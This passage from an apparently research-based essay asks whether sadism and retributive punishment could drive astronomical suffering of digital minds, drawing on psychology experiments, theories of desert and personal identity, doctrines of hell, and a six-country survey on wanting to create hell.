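The critics have a better argument if sadists need to see their victims suffer, because one person can watch only so many. A sadist who spent sixteen hours a day looking at victims, for one second each, would see about a billion in fifty years. That estimate is very generous, since most of the pleasure presumably comes from following a victim's reactions, which takes longer than a second. If he spent an hour on each victim and watched for two hours a day, he would see about 36,500 in the same period. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of minds that a single star might support. More computers wouldn't give him more time to watch, although a longer life would, and a sadist whose own mind ran on a computer might watch much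 faster.

However, the experiments suggest that sadists can enjoy suffering they don't see, if they are told about it. In one of the eight studies, the researchers falsely told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the rest that it had been only a little annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed themselves more than others only if they believed that the victim had really suffered.

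Sadistic people can apparently sometimes enjoy suffering they didn't inflict, but reading about harm seems to have a weaker effect. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read short descriptions of people being harmed. Those who scored higher on everyday sadism reported slightly more positive feelings, with a correlation of 0.13 for emotional harm and 0.22 for harm in general (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Sadism was more strongly correlated with willingness to inflict such harm, at 0.37 and 0.44. *I like it because it hurts you*, which combined four studies with 2,653 participants, found that sadistic people are more likely to blame victims, partly because they take pleasure in the victims' suffering.

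The Epilepsy Society warns that trolls sometimes send flashing images to people with epilepsy in the hope of causing seizures. The sender often never learns whether it worked. He may enjoy imagining the seizure or only want to shock people, but he clearly doesn't need to be present.

So people can enjoy suffering they don't witness, but that doesn't show that their pleasure grows with the number of unseen victims. A participant who hears about a migraine he has just caused in one person can easily picture it. Someone who owned a trillion tormented minds would know about nearly all of them only as a number on a screen. None of these experiments varied the number of unseen victims, so there is no direct evidence. Psychologists who study compassion have often found that people feel little more for thousands of sufferers than for one, and it would be odd if sadists were much more sensitive to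 large numbers than charitable people are. If pleasure in suffering works similarly, the owner probably wouldn't be any happier with two trillion victims than with one trillion.

He might also enjoy the number out of pride or a love of power, as a collector enjoys the size of his collection or a tyrant the size of his empire. That enjoyment could grow with the number of victims even if his pleasure in their pain didn't. The experiments can't rule this out, because they gave participants nothing to be proud of.

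Distance may also make cruelty easier by reducing pity. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) asked students to test a machine that supposedly crushed ladybirds. They had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. Some sat beside the machine, and others watched it by video from another room. Among the 205 students analysed, those in the other room felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, against 5.91 for those beside the machine. They also killed slightly more insects beyond the required two (4.96 on average, against 4.37), but this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same procedure found a significant increase in killing.

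Katz and colleagues weren't studying sadists, and the students they studied thought the machine had scientific and commercial uses. But pity helps stop people with mildly cruel wishes from acting on them. Someone who would be horrified by a victim screaming in their kitchen might feel very little about one in a distant data centre. Distance could therefore reduce the pleasure a committed sadist gets from each victim while making it easier for many other people to be cruel.

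### Victims that feel nothing

If imitations could satisfy sadists, nobody would have to suffer for their pleasure. In a sense, psychologists have already shown that imitations can work. The grinder killed no bugs and the stranger in the next room heard no noise, but participants who believed the harm was real enjoyed it.

Sadistic participants had to believe the harm was real, however. When the researchers said that the noise had done no real harm, they felt less pleasure than participants who weren't sadistic. Chester suggests that persuading sadists that their victims aren't suffering might discourage them, though he says the idea needs more testing. A victim that the sadist knew to be an imitation would presumably disappoint him in the same way. A company that rented out simulated victims might be able to deceive its customers about whether the victims suffered, but a sadist who built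 his own would know if they were imitations.

Chatbots complicate this, because people disagree about whether AI systems can feel anything. Some people describe online how they enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or distressing scenes. Players of *The Sims*, a computer game about running a household, have long tormented their characters too. Such behavior is weaker evidence of sadism than it might seem. A player may want to see what the game will allow, or may enjoy playing a villain because nobody gets hurt. A player who would be appalled to learn that a character could suffer isn't a sadist, though he may have hurt one without knowing it.

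The nearest evidence on whether stand-ins would keep sadists away from real victims or increase their appetite for them is about violent video games. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, people who were more sadistic reported playing these games more. They were also in less of a bad mood than other players after a violent game in the laboratory, but not after a nonviolent one. The link between sadism and good mood was about the same after either sort of game. So a violent game may relieve something that a sadist would otherwise relieve by hurting someone.

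Relief can also become a habit. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou found in 2017 that repeated exposure to violent video games predicted higher everyday sadism over time. Neither finding shows whether players go on to hurt more or fewer real people. Violence against characters in a shooting game is also weak evidence about cruelty to a chatbot that begs for mercy and remembers earlier conversations. If stand-ins replace real victims for most sadists, they could prevent a great deal of suffering. But they would help least with sadists who insist on real pain, and those sadists would do the most harm.

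### Many sadists with few victims each

Suppose the critics are right that every sadist tires of cruelty, wants to watch it, and never has more than a hundred victims, however rich he becomes. If 1% of a population of 10 billion are sadists of this sort, there are 100 million of them, and together they could have as many as 10 billion victims, which is more than the number of people now alive. If the population grows to 10 trillion and the share of sadists stays the same, the number of victims could reach 10 trillion without any change in the individual sadist's appetite.

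This is the strongest reply to the argument from satiation, because it holds even if that argument is correct. The number of victims would still be enormous as long as cruelty required few resources and a small share of people were willing to inflict it.

The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that 1% of people would want to torture a hundred minds each. The true share could be far lower, and the total number of victims would fall in proportion. In Maastricht, 11% of the participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs, and *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* (Quansah and Gagnon, 2023) points out that aggression can feel good even to very nonviolent people in some circumstances. But feeling a moment's pleasure in a task set by a scientist is very different from wanting to torture a hundred minds. Sadistic traits range from enjoying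 someone's embarrassment to enjoying torture and murder, and people at the mild end are far more common. Pity, shame and fear of the law would also stop many people who might otherwise enjoy torture. If the share were one person in a million, the 10 billion people would have a million victims between them.

The average of a hundred victims is just as uncertain, but it could instead be too low, because a few people with very large appetites could want more victims than everyone else combined. If one in a million of the 100 million sadists wanted a billion victims, those hundred people would have 100 billion, ten times as many as all the rest. We can learn about common sorts of people from experiments with 71 or 120 participants, but even the 2,255 participants in the eight studies would be very unlikely to include one of the hundred.

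Many small sadists would at least be weaker than one cruel ruler. They would have no army, and most would probably obey a law against torturing digital minds if they expected to be caught. But catching them would be difficult, because a hundred victims might fit on one person's private computer and couldn't call the police unless their owner let them. Today the police need some reason for suspicion before they search a home for abused children. Reliable protection for digital minds might require inspections without any such reason, and innocent people would have good grounds to object.

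## Does the wish to punish grow with the number of offenders?

A sadist can enjoy hurting almost anybody, but someone who wants retribution needs a culprit. That limits whom he will hurt but may not limit how many, since he may have as much reason to punish the thousandth murderer as the first.

### Punishment that deters nobody

Some reasons for punishing can be satisfied without punishing every offender. If we only want to deter burglars, we can stop once burglary is rare, and making an example of a few may be enough. A retributivist can't stop there, because he thinks the burglars who got away still deserve punishment.

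When researchers ask people to justify criminal punishment, they usually hear both kinds of reason, according to Science News' *Why people punish*. The psychologist John Darley told the magazine that asking people is a flawed method because they often don't know why they decide as they do. Psychologists therefore prefer to test which facts change the punishment people choose. In the usual experiment, described on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), participants read short accounts of crimes and choose a punishment for each, while the researchers vary how wrong the act was, how much the offender was to blame, or how much good the punishment could do. Kevin Carlsmith and Darley reviewed this research in 2008 and argued that people mostly punish according to what offenders deserve. In one of Carlsmith's experiments, 42 people looked at nine pieces of information about a crime,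 and 97% picked a retributive one as the most useful for choosing a sentence.

Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes two further tests from his work with Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade. People who punish to deter should want heavier penalties for offences that usually go undetected, because offenders who expect to get away with it will ignore light penalties. In one test, different people judged the same case with different chances of detection, and the chance did not affect the damages they awarded. In the other, a strong majority disapproved of judges who reduced a penalty because detection was likely.

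Retribution may also motivate some cruelty that its supporters defend as useful. Carlsmith (2008), in *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution*, argued from an experiment that people endorse torturing detainees more for retribution than for information.

Psychologists still disagree about why people punish. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?*, an editorial on attempts to replicate this research, treats the desire to punish as too well established to need more replication, but the reasons for it as unsettled. Many punishers seem to want offenders to know why they are being punished. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment by Molnar and colleagues in which people accepted a milder punishment for an unfair partner if the partner would read why he had lost money.

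Evolution could explain why people want revenge even when it is useless. Once someone has stolen your goat, fighting him is dangerous and may not get the goat back. A person who weighed the risks each time would often let the theft go, and his neighbours would learn that they could rob him. A person known to take revenge however dangerous it was would be robbed less often. Natural selection could therefore favour people who wanted revenge for its own sake, although the desire would have spread because it deterred thieves.

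Krasnow et al. (2016) apply this to people who punish wrongs done to strangers. They argue that we treat a person's behaviour towards others as a sign of how he will treat us. In their experiment, punishers who didn't know how a player would treat them inferred it from how he had treated somebody else, and punished him accordingly. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) suggests that retributive feelings are linked to making up the victim's loss as well as to deterrence.

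If revenge evolved as a defence against exploitation, it should respond most strongly to people who could exploit us, and our ancestors knew perhaps a few hundred such people. Nobody ever had a billion enemies within reach, so there was no selection for wanting that many people punished, or for a limit on how many we want punished.

### Anger at a particular person

Critics say that people want to hurt particular victims. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) describes an experiment that seems to support them. Participants played a game in which they could share money with a group or keep it. Those who had shared could then pay to punish someone who hadn't. They punished more when the researchers had identified the offender, even though the identification told them nothing meaningful about him. They also reported more anger, which statistically accounted for the difference in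 punishment. If anger works like this, a billion anonymous offenders should each provoke far less of it than one identified offender.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, list several in which people were more lenient towards identified offenders, including some who had dropped litter or broken a contract. They suspect that results differ with the punisher's role, because being able to picture the offender makes victims angrier but helps onlookers see the offender's side. In 2024, Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before data are collected, accepted their plan to test this. The researchers also note several failed replications of the better-known finding that people help identified victims more, and a reanalysis that found strong evidence against an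 average effect.

The difference between victims and onlookers matters because anyone who punished on an astronomical scale would be an onlooker to nearly all the offences. If Blanke and Twardawski are right, anonymity would protect offenders from their victims' anger but lead everyone else to treat them more harshly. However, these experiments varied what people knew about one offender, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding more offenders.

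### More victims, milder judgments

The psychologists Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell varied the number of victims in a 2011 paper on what they called the scope-severity paradox. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, 60 people judged a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients, and they thought his crime less serious if he had 30 victims than three. They also described a typical victim in less detail when there were 30, which suggests that they pictured the victims less vividly. When the researchers made the victims easier to identify, the difference disappeared, but people still didn't punish the adviser more for harming more clients. In 136 real American poisoning cases, juries awarded higher punitive damages when fewer people were harmed.

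Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, similarly found that participants wanted less punishment for someone whose unethical act had hurt several people than for someone who had hurt one. Participants also awarded each victim less compensation when there were several.

This shows that outrage can respond badly to large numbers, but both papers varied the number of people an offender had harmed. The victims of retributive cruelty would be the offenders themselves, so a direct test would keep the offence the same and vary the number of people who committed it.

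### More offenders

Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), in *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, varied the number of offenders in stories read by 779 people in France. In one story, some participants read about a financial adviser who had diverted €300,000 from his employer. Others read about two advisers, or about 30, who had each taken €300,000 from different companies without coordinating. Participants rated how serious each adviser's act was and chose a fine of up to five times the amount stolen. In a second story, entrepreneurs had each illegally gained €10 million through false declarations, and participants could sentence each to up to ten years in prison.

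The recommended punishment for each offender didn't depend on how many offenders there were. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other factors, people rated the adviser's theft as more serious when he had acted alone or with one other person, but they didn't recommend a larger fine.

If each of 30 people gets the sentence that one would get alone, their total punishment is 30 times as large. Some participants read about a single entrepreneur who had gained €300 million, as much as the 30 entrepreneurs together, so the total harm was the same. They didn't give him a significantly longer sentence than each of the 30 received. The total prison time therefore depended mainly on the number of offenders, although the ten-year limit may have stopped some participants from giving the single entrepreneur a longer sentence.

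This is the best evidence that retribution grows in proportion to the number of offenders, but participants only assigned sentences on paper and gave up nothing to punish anyone. The researchers also didn't ask how much it mattered that all 30 offenders suffer rather than just 20, which is closer to what we would need to know to predict how someone would spend a galaxy's resources.

*Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* (El Zein, Seikus and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 150 people played games for real money. Either one player or a group of three offered to share points with somebody else. In one game, an onlooker with five points could give up one to cut a stingy player's points by 30%, or to do the same to all three members of a stingy group. If people valued each offender's punishment separately, they should have punished groups more often than individuals,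 but they did not. The researchers also reanalysed an older game with four players and found that punishment became less common as more players failed to contribute.

One possible explanation for the first result is that the group's offer was an average, so two mean members might have outvoted a generous one, and the onlooker couldn't punish them separately. In the older game, players may have decided that keeping their money was normal if everyone was doing it. Both explanations suggest that being in a crowd can protect offenders from punishment, but it wouldn't protect them much if the punisher knew exactly what each person had done and considered it unforgivable.

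Offenders who act together may also seem less guilty individually. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 people about cases such as a climber who kills her friend by strapping her into a harness she knows is faulty. Participants assigned the climber less punishment if two others had joined in. This reduction also appeared for accidental deaths, but not for failed murder attempts. The researchers infer that people divide responsibility for a death among those who caused it, but that malicious intentions can't be divided in the same way.

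In a further experiment, the discount was much smaller for victimless offences that people found disgusting, such as desecrating a grave. This is worrying because it suggests that large numbers of offenders may not always dilute punishment. A million heretics don't jointly cause one death, and a persecutor who thinks heresy is wicked in itself has no reason to divide the blame among them.

The reduction in punishment for joint killings also looks too small to keep the total from rising. For three killers to receive no more punishment in total than one, each would have to get only a third as much, and the ratings fell by much less than that. So people who set sentences in hypothetical cases seem to punish roughly in proportion to the number of offenders, while people who pay to punish don't become more eager to do so as the number rises. None of these experiments had more than 30 offenders,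 so applying their results to a trillion would be a very large extrapolation.

Anger may matter less than is assumed in these experiments, because large-scale punishment usually depends on rules. The United States keeps nearly two million people in prisons and jails, and no voter is angry with each of them. Legislators set the penalty for a crime once, and officials apply it to everyone convicted. A ruler with computers could order a punishment for a class of offenders without picturing any of them, and giving the order would be no harder for a billion people than for ten.

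### Whether revenge satisfies

Punishing an offender may prolong the avenger's interest in him. In 2008, Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had participants play an investment game with another player who urged everyone to cooperate and then failed to do so himself. Only some participants had a chance to punish him. People expected punishment to make them feel better, but those who punished him felt worse than those who couldn't, and they kept thinking about him for longer. The researchers suggested that punishing someone makes him seem important, while people who can't take revenge play down the offence and move on.

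This only partly supports the critics. If revenge disappoints people, they may learn to want less of it. But someone who can't stop thinking about an enemy may decide the enemy hasn't suffered enough and punish him for longer. Neither reaction obviously leads to more victims. Revenge in a short game over a little money may also feel different from revenge on a murderer.

The bigger problem is that a person can want justice without expecting to enjoy it. A judge who dislikes sending people to prison may still think it his duty, and he is unlikely to release the fortieth robber because he took no pleasure in sentencing the first 39. So boredom, which can limit sadism, is a poor limit on punishment motivated by duty. To find a limit on that, we have to look at what people think offenders deserve.

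### What desert allows

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this is a reason to punish them, whether or not any good comes of it. Some versions hold only that guilt makes punishment permissible, so that we still need some other reason to inflict it, while stronger ones hold that guilt is itself a reason to punish and perhaps makes punishment a duty. Immanuel Kant, who held the stronger view, thought that if an island people agreed to disband and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though they would have no society left to protect.

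Kant's islanders must punish every murderer, but only once each. Most retributivists also accept proportionality, the principle that a punishment should be no worse than the offence deserves. A thief who has served his sentence deserves no further punishment, however rich the state becomes. Punishing an innocent person is wrong on this view, even when there are no guilty people left to punish.

Suppose the linear agent from the worked example wants only guilty people to suffer, and there are 10,000 of them. He still keeps his first million units for other purposes, but he spends only the next 10,000 on punishment and keeps the rest. Even with 10^30 units, he has 10,000 victims. His wish to punish grows in proportion to the number of offenders, but once he has enough resources to punish them all, having more doesn't increase it.

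Retributivism normally gives no reason to create more offenders in order to punish them. Believing that murderers deserve punishment doesn't commit someone to creating murderers, just as believing in keeping promises doesn't commit him to making pointless promises so that he can keep them. A version of retributivism that treated just punishment as a positive good might give such a reason, since more guilty people would mean more of that good. G. E. Moore came close to this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that wickedness with suitable punishment can be better than wickedness that goes unpunished. But he left open whether the combination is ever good in itself. If it is merely less bad, creating offenders makes things worse even if they all get what they deserve.

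### Copies of the guilty

Copying makes it harder to say how many offenders there are. Suppose a man whose mind runs on a computer murders his business partner and then makes 999 copies of himself, each of whom remembers the murder and is glad he did it. If he had not copied himself, a court would have sentenced him to 20 years.

The court could give the murderer and his 999 copies 20 years each, which makes 20,000 years of punishment for a single murder. It could treat the sentence as a joint debt, so that each serves about a week. Or it could punish only the original, because the copies didn't exist at the time of the murder. The last two options would make copying an effective way to escape justice. If the court punished only the original, the murderer could arrange to have the original deleted, and the 999 copies, who remember the murder with pleasure, would go free.

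Philosophers' theories of personal identity give different answers about whether a murderer's copies share his guilt. John Locke held that we are responsible for the acts we are conscious of having done, which seems to make every copy guilty. Derek Parfit argued that when one person divides into two, the important question is how closely each is connected to the earlier person by memory, intention and character. Which of them is the original may matter much less than we think. He also thought that a convict who had become only weakly connected to the person he was when he committed the crime might deserve less punishment. On that view, new copies would be about as guilty as the murderer, but a copy that had lived a decent life for 500 years would be much less guilty.

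Copies made before the murder are easier to judge because they didn't kill anyone, though they may have had the same bad character. A copy made a minute beforehand might already have decided to commit the murder, and some people would think him nearly as wicked as the murderer, but courts don't normally punish a decision that nobody acts on.

The copies that matter most for astronomical cruelty are those a punisher would make. Suppose a court has one murderer in custody and copies him a million times so that a million of him can suffer. Each copy would remember the crime and understand why he was suffering, as many punishers want an offender to. But the murderer didn't gain anything or escape any punishment by being copied. The punisher himself created the supposed need for another million punishments, and if retributivism gives no reason to create murderers, it gives no reason to create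 these copies. The most sensible rule would probably be that an offender can't reduce his punishment by copying himself and a punisher can't increase it by copying him.

A cruel punisher could try to get around this by copying the prisoner at the start of the sentence. When the sentence ends, he deletes the prisoner and starts the copy, who remembers the crime but none of the punishment. He can repeat this, claiming each time that the man in front of him hasn't yet been punished for his crime. To prevent this, the law would have to count what earlier versions of a prisoner had suffered.

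People seeking revenge may not care about such rules. If a dictator had murdered a million people, each victim's family might want a copy of him to punish. No family would think it was asking for too much, but together they would want a million copies. Even this number would depend on how many people the dictator had wronged, and giving the families more computers wouldn't increase it.

### Sentences longer than a life

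Technology could also lengthen a prison sentence without adding any offenders. In 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed this on *Practical Ethics*, an Oxford University blog, after a British court sentenced a couple to at least 30 years in prison for murdering the woman's four-year-old son, Daniel Pelka, whom they had starved and beaten. To many people, 30 years seemed too little. Roache considered how future technology might make such a sentence more severe. Life-extending drugs or other treatments could keep offenders alive for hundreds of years in prison. If engineers could run a copy of an offender's mind a million times faster than a brain, the copy could live through a thousand-year sentence in under nine hours.

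The proposal reached a much wider audience in 2014, after *Aeon* magazine interviewed Roache. Newspapers reported the thousand-year sentence, sometimes as if scientists were planning it, and many readers were appalled. Roache replied that she was exploring these punishments and not recommending them. She had told *Aeon* that thinking about future punishments could help us understand today's punishments better, and asked whether it is really humane to lock someone up for much of the only life he will have.

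The reaction suggests that many people feel there is a limit to how much punishment even a child's murderers deserve. But angry readers aren't a representative sample, and courts already pass sentences too long for anyone to serve. In 2004, an Oklahoma judge gave Terry Nichols 161 consecutive life sentences for his part in the Oklahoma City bombing. Such a sentence is mostly symbolic now, but a government with Roache's technology could carry it out.

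Roache's cases involve only two offenders, so the number of victims doesn't grow, though the resources used might, because faster minds need more hardware. Whether proportionality prevents this growth depends on whether it sets a number of years or only requires longer sentences for worse crimes. If it only ranks crimes, 10,000 years for robbery and 30,000 for murder are as proportionate as 10 and 30.

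Research on damages gives some reason to worry about how people punish when the scale has no maximum. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. The cases varied in the plaintiff's suffering and the size of the defendant's firm, so the study didn't test how people respond to more offenders. When participants answered on a scale with a maximum, they largely agreed about how outrageous each firm's conduct was and how severely to punish it. When they had to name a sum in dollars, their answers varied wildly. In Sunstein's example, a group that rates a firm's conduct at the very top of the scale might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. People know that an act deserves severe punishment but have little sense of what number that corresponds to.

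Discussion tended to raise damages awards. In a later study with about 3,000 people, juries of six awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and in 27% of cases they awarded at least as much as their harshest member had wanted. One jury whose members had favoured between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million.

Human lifespans have put a rough limit on prison sentences. If that limit disappeared, the number of years might become as arbitrary as dollar amounts, and a group of outraged people could easily talk each other into a thousand years. Courts have habits that would restrain them. In England, Canada and Australia, for example, judges sentencing someone for many offences don't just add up the usual terms, partly because the total could be crushing. This shortens the total sentence for one person who commits 30 burglaries, but not for 30 people who commit one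 each.

### When the guilty are many

Proportionality therefore limits the punishment of each offender fairly well, but not the number of offenders punished. The lack of a limit on numbers does little harm today, because serious offenders are a small minority. Roughly half a million of the world's about eight billion people are murdered each year, and even a ruler who punished every murderer savagely would have far fewer victims than the number of people a single star could support.

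A much larger population would have more offenders. If murder stayed as common as it is now, a civilisation of 10^25 people would have more than 10^20 murders a year. Such a civilisation might well prevent nearly all of these murders, since a society that can run minds on computers can presumably also protect them. If it didn't, ordinary retributivists could want an astronomical number of people to suffer without being any more vengeful than people are today.

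The number of offenders also depends on what counts as an offence. A government that punishes disbelief or the wrong ancestry may have billions of people to punish, far more than one that punishes only murder, and ideologies have widened the class of enemies this way. If an offence is infinitely bad, as some believers in hell think every sin against God is, no finite punishment could be enough, so there is no ceiling on the punishment for each offender either.

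## Can belief in hell make punishment unlimited?

Ordinary punishment is limited because lives are short and few people commit serious crimes, and even a murder victim's family may eventually feel that the killer has suffered enough. But in the harshest Christian and Islamic teaching about hell, punishment never ends, much of humanity deserves it, and the saved are glad of it.

Belief in hell is common. The Blaze's *Understanding hell* cites a 2021 Pew survey in which 79% of American Christians and 28% of Americans with no religious affiliation believed in it. Most believers would presumably be horrified by the idea of building a hell themselves, but the doctrine that God punishes sinners forever could give someone who wanted to build one reasons to go much further than ordinary retributivism allows.

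### What the doctrines add

Jesus warns of hell repeatedly in the Gospels. In the Quran (4:56), God says he will give unbelievers new skin whenever the fire burns through the old, so that they keep feeling the pain. The owner of a digital mind could do much the same by restoring the mind to an earlier state whenever it stopped responding to pain.

The number of the damned may also be very large. Two hadiths (reports of Muhammad's words) in *Sahih al-Bukhari*, the most authoritative collection in Sunni Islam, put the ratio of damned to saved at about 100 to 1 and about 1,000 to 1. In the second, Muhammad reassures his companions that nearly all the damned will come from Gog and Magog, the hordes of the last days, so the ratio can't simply be applied to the people around them. Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, also expected more people to be damned than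 saved. If about 10^11 human beings have ever lived, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would put all but roughly 100 million of them in hell.

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas taught that the saved see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice in them. He said they rejoice because of God's justice and their own escape, not because they enjoy the pain itself, so their motive is retributive rather than sadistic. A believer who took the saved as his model wouldn't need a cruel temperament to welcome such suffering, and he might come to regard his own pity as a failure to appreciate justice.

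### Infinite guilt

Endless punishment for the sins of one short life seems disproportionate. One traditional defence is that the sins are much worse than they seem. Anselm of Canterbury, writing in the 1090s, argued that if God forbade a single glance, nobody should take it even to save the whole of creation. In the 1730s the American preacher Jonathan Edwards set out the argument more formally. He reasoned that an offence is worse the more we owe to the one we offend, and that we owe God infinite love and obedience because he is infinitely great. Any sin against God would therefore be infinitely bad and deserve infinite punishment. Aquinas had already argued that such a punishment must last forever, because a finite creature can't feel infinitely intense pain and so only the duration can be infinite.

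The first step has some support in everyday morality. Most people think it worse to kill a dog than a daisy, and worse still to kill a person. But they no longer think it worse to kill a duke than a dustman, so it isn't obvious that God's rank should make an offence against him worse. People also tend to blame someone less if he couldn't grasp how serious his wrong was, and no human could fully grasp an infinite wrong.

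The philosopher Thomas Talbott, who believes that God will eventually save everyone, objects that the argument destroys the proportionality it was supposed to satisfy. If even the smallest sin is infinitely bad, a white lie and a massacre both deserve infinite punishment, so lesser crimes can't receive lesser penalties. A defender can answer that two endless punishments may differ in intensity. In Dante's *Inferno*, some of the damned only sigh while others lie frozen in ice. This allows worse punishments for worse sins, but it doesn't explain why someone who told a white lie should suffer forever.

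In the worked example, an agent who wanted only 10,000 guilty people to suffer had no use for more resources once he could punish them all. If he thought each of them infinitely guilty, he could use the extra resources to run their minds faster or for longer. He would still have 10,000 victims, but their suffering would grow with his resources.

### Sinning in hell

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended endless punishment differently. He held that the damned remain wicked and keep sinning, so they keep deserving punishment. This argument doesn't require any single sin to be infinitely bad.

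Whether the punishment would be endless depends on how fast the damned sin. Suppose a man arrives in hell with a sentence of 100 years, and his sins during each year there add six months. He serves the 100 years, then the 50 added during that time, then 25, and so on, and goes free after 200 years. His punishment is endless only if each year in hell adds at least another year.

The main objection is a dilemma about whether the damned can stop sinning. If they can, some might repent, given unlimited time, and would then stop earning new punishment. If they can't, it is hard to see how they deserve punishment for continuing to sin. One reply is that they are still to blame because they lost the ability to stop through their own free choices on earth, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. That is plausible for a single crash, but less plausible for sins that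 continue for a billion years.

The objection is even more serious for a hell that people might build. A prisoner in agony would probably curse his jailer, and a jailer who could edit the prisoner's mind could guarantee it. The jailer would then be causing the offences he punished, like a court that copies a murderer to have more murderers to punish.

### Why most believers would refuse

Neither argument makes humans responsible for running hell. Christians and Muslims traditionally hold that God created it and that he alone decides who belongs there. Paul tells the Christians of Rome not to take revenge, because vengeance belongs to God. David Althaus and his co-authors write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) that they know of no serious theologian who has ever advocated building a hell with technology, and that they expect most would consider the idea blasphemous.

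Many believers reject eternal torment. Universalists think that God will eventually save everyone. Origen speculated along these lines in the third century, and Hans Urs von Balthasar and Karl Rahner returned to the subject in the twentieth (First Things, *The Economist's Hell*, 2013). Annihilationists think that unsaved sinners cease to exist. National Geographic (2016) traces the current debate about this view to *The Fire That Consumes*, a 1982 book by Edward Fudge, who argued that the biblical case for unending conscious torment may be weaker than most people suppose. An annihilationist who wanted to carry out God's sentence on a digital mind would delete it rather than torment it.

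In Islam, Sufis emphasise God's mercy over retribution, and the fourteenth-century theologian Ibn Taymiyya argued that the punishments of hell would one day end. In Buddhism and Hinduism, the nearest equivalent to hell is Naraka, where wrongdoers stay only until they have worked off their bad karma. Their suffering is a natural consequence of what they did, so it can happen without anyone wanting it.

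Some Christians who accept hell don't think of it as an infinite prison sentence. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, Christ's descent into hell became the main image of the resurrection in Orthodox Christianity, and it symbolises the release of the dead from Satan's tyranny. In The Lamp's *On Hell*, the philosopher Rémi Brague accepts the phrase "eternal punishment" but warns against thinking of eternity as an infinite length of time. If he is right, a trillion years of torture by a machine wouldn't be what Christians call eternal punishment.

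These are strong restraints on believers who care about theology. They do less to restrain someone who misunderstands it or wants an excuse.

### A survey in six countries

To find out how many people would want a hell if they could have one, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They based their results on the 1,084 whose answers met their standards. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that they wanted a system of endless punishment to exist. The third was that they would personally create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" if they could.

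People often agree with a fierce statement without thinking about what it means, so the researchers also used a stricter measure. To meet it, participants had to rate a statement at least five out of seven. When asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they had to choose "Forever", the last of eleven options. They also had to say that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

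| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: other four countries | Met the strict measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Met the strict measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Wants such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The strict measure makes the most difference in Pakistan, where 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Some participants may have wanted hell as a deterrent, which would be an instrumental motive. Someone with only that motive should prefer that nobody ever goes there.

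People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a questionnaire about sadism, with a rank correlation of 0.25. The researchers had chosen a questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer, so the correlation isn't just a result of asking the same question twice. Wanting to create hell also correlated with signs of fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The strongest of these correlations was with wanting society always to uphold one's own core beliefs, whether or not other people agreed. The correlation with believing that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and beyond doubt was 0.32.

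All these correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the variation in people's ranking on the hell question. Some of the link with fanaticism may also come from people who agree with almost any statement, since they would tend to endorse both hell and the fanatical claims. Still, the results suggest that the wish for hell isn't simply sadism expressed in religious terms.

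### Were people answering seriously?

The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the participants. To be included, people had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a believable age. The survey also asked what share of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and, on a later page, what share deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed all the tests.

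Still stricter rules left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less retributive. The samples weren't representative of their countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. People who take online surveys for money also have a reason to rush. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some participants may have treated the statements as little more than a chance to condemn evil people.

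A commenter on the essay was surprised by a table that seemed to show a quarter of Chinese participants condemning at least 58% of humanity to eternal pain. He suspected a mix-up or random answers. Althaus replied that the table covered nearly everyone who had taken the survey, including people who hadn't paid attention. Among Chinese participants who passed the attention checks, the top quarter condemned at least 10% of humanity. The commenter replied that if the Chinese participants had been so much more careless than the British and American ones, their filtered answers were probably less reliable too. He passed on a suggestion to estimate each person's carelessness statistically, partly from how quickly they had answered.

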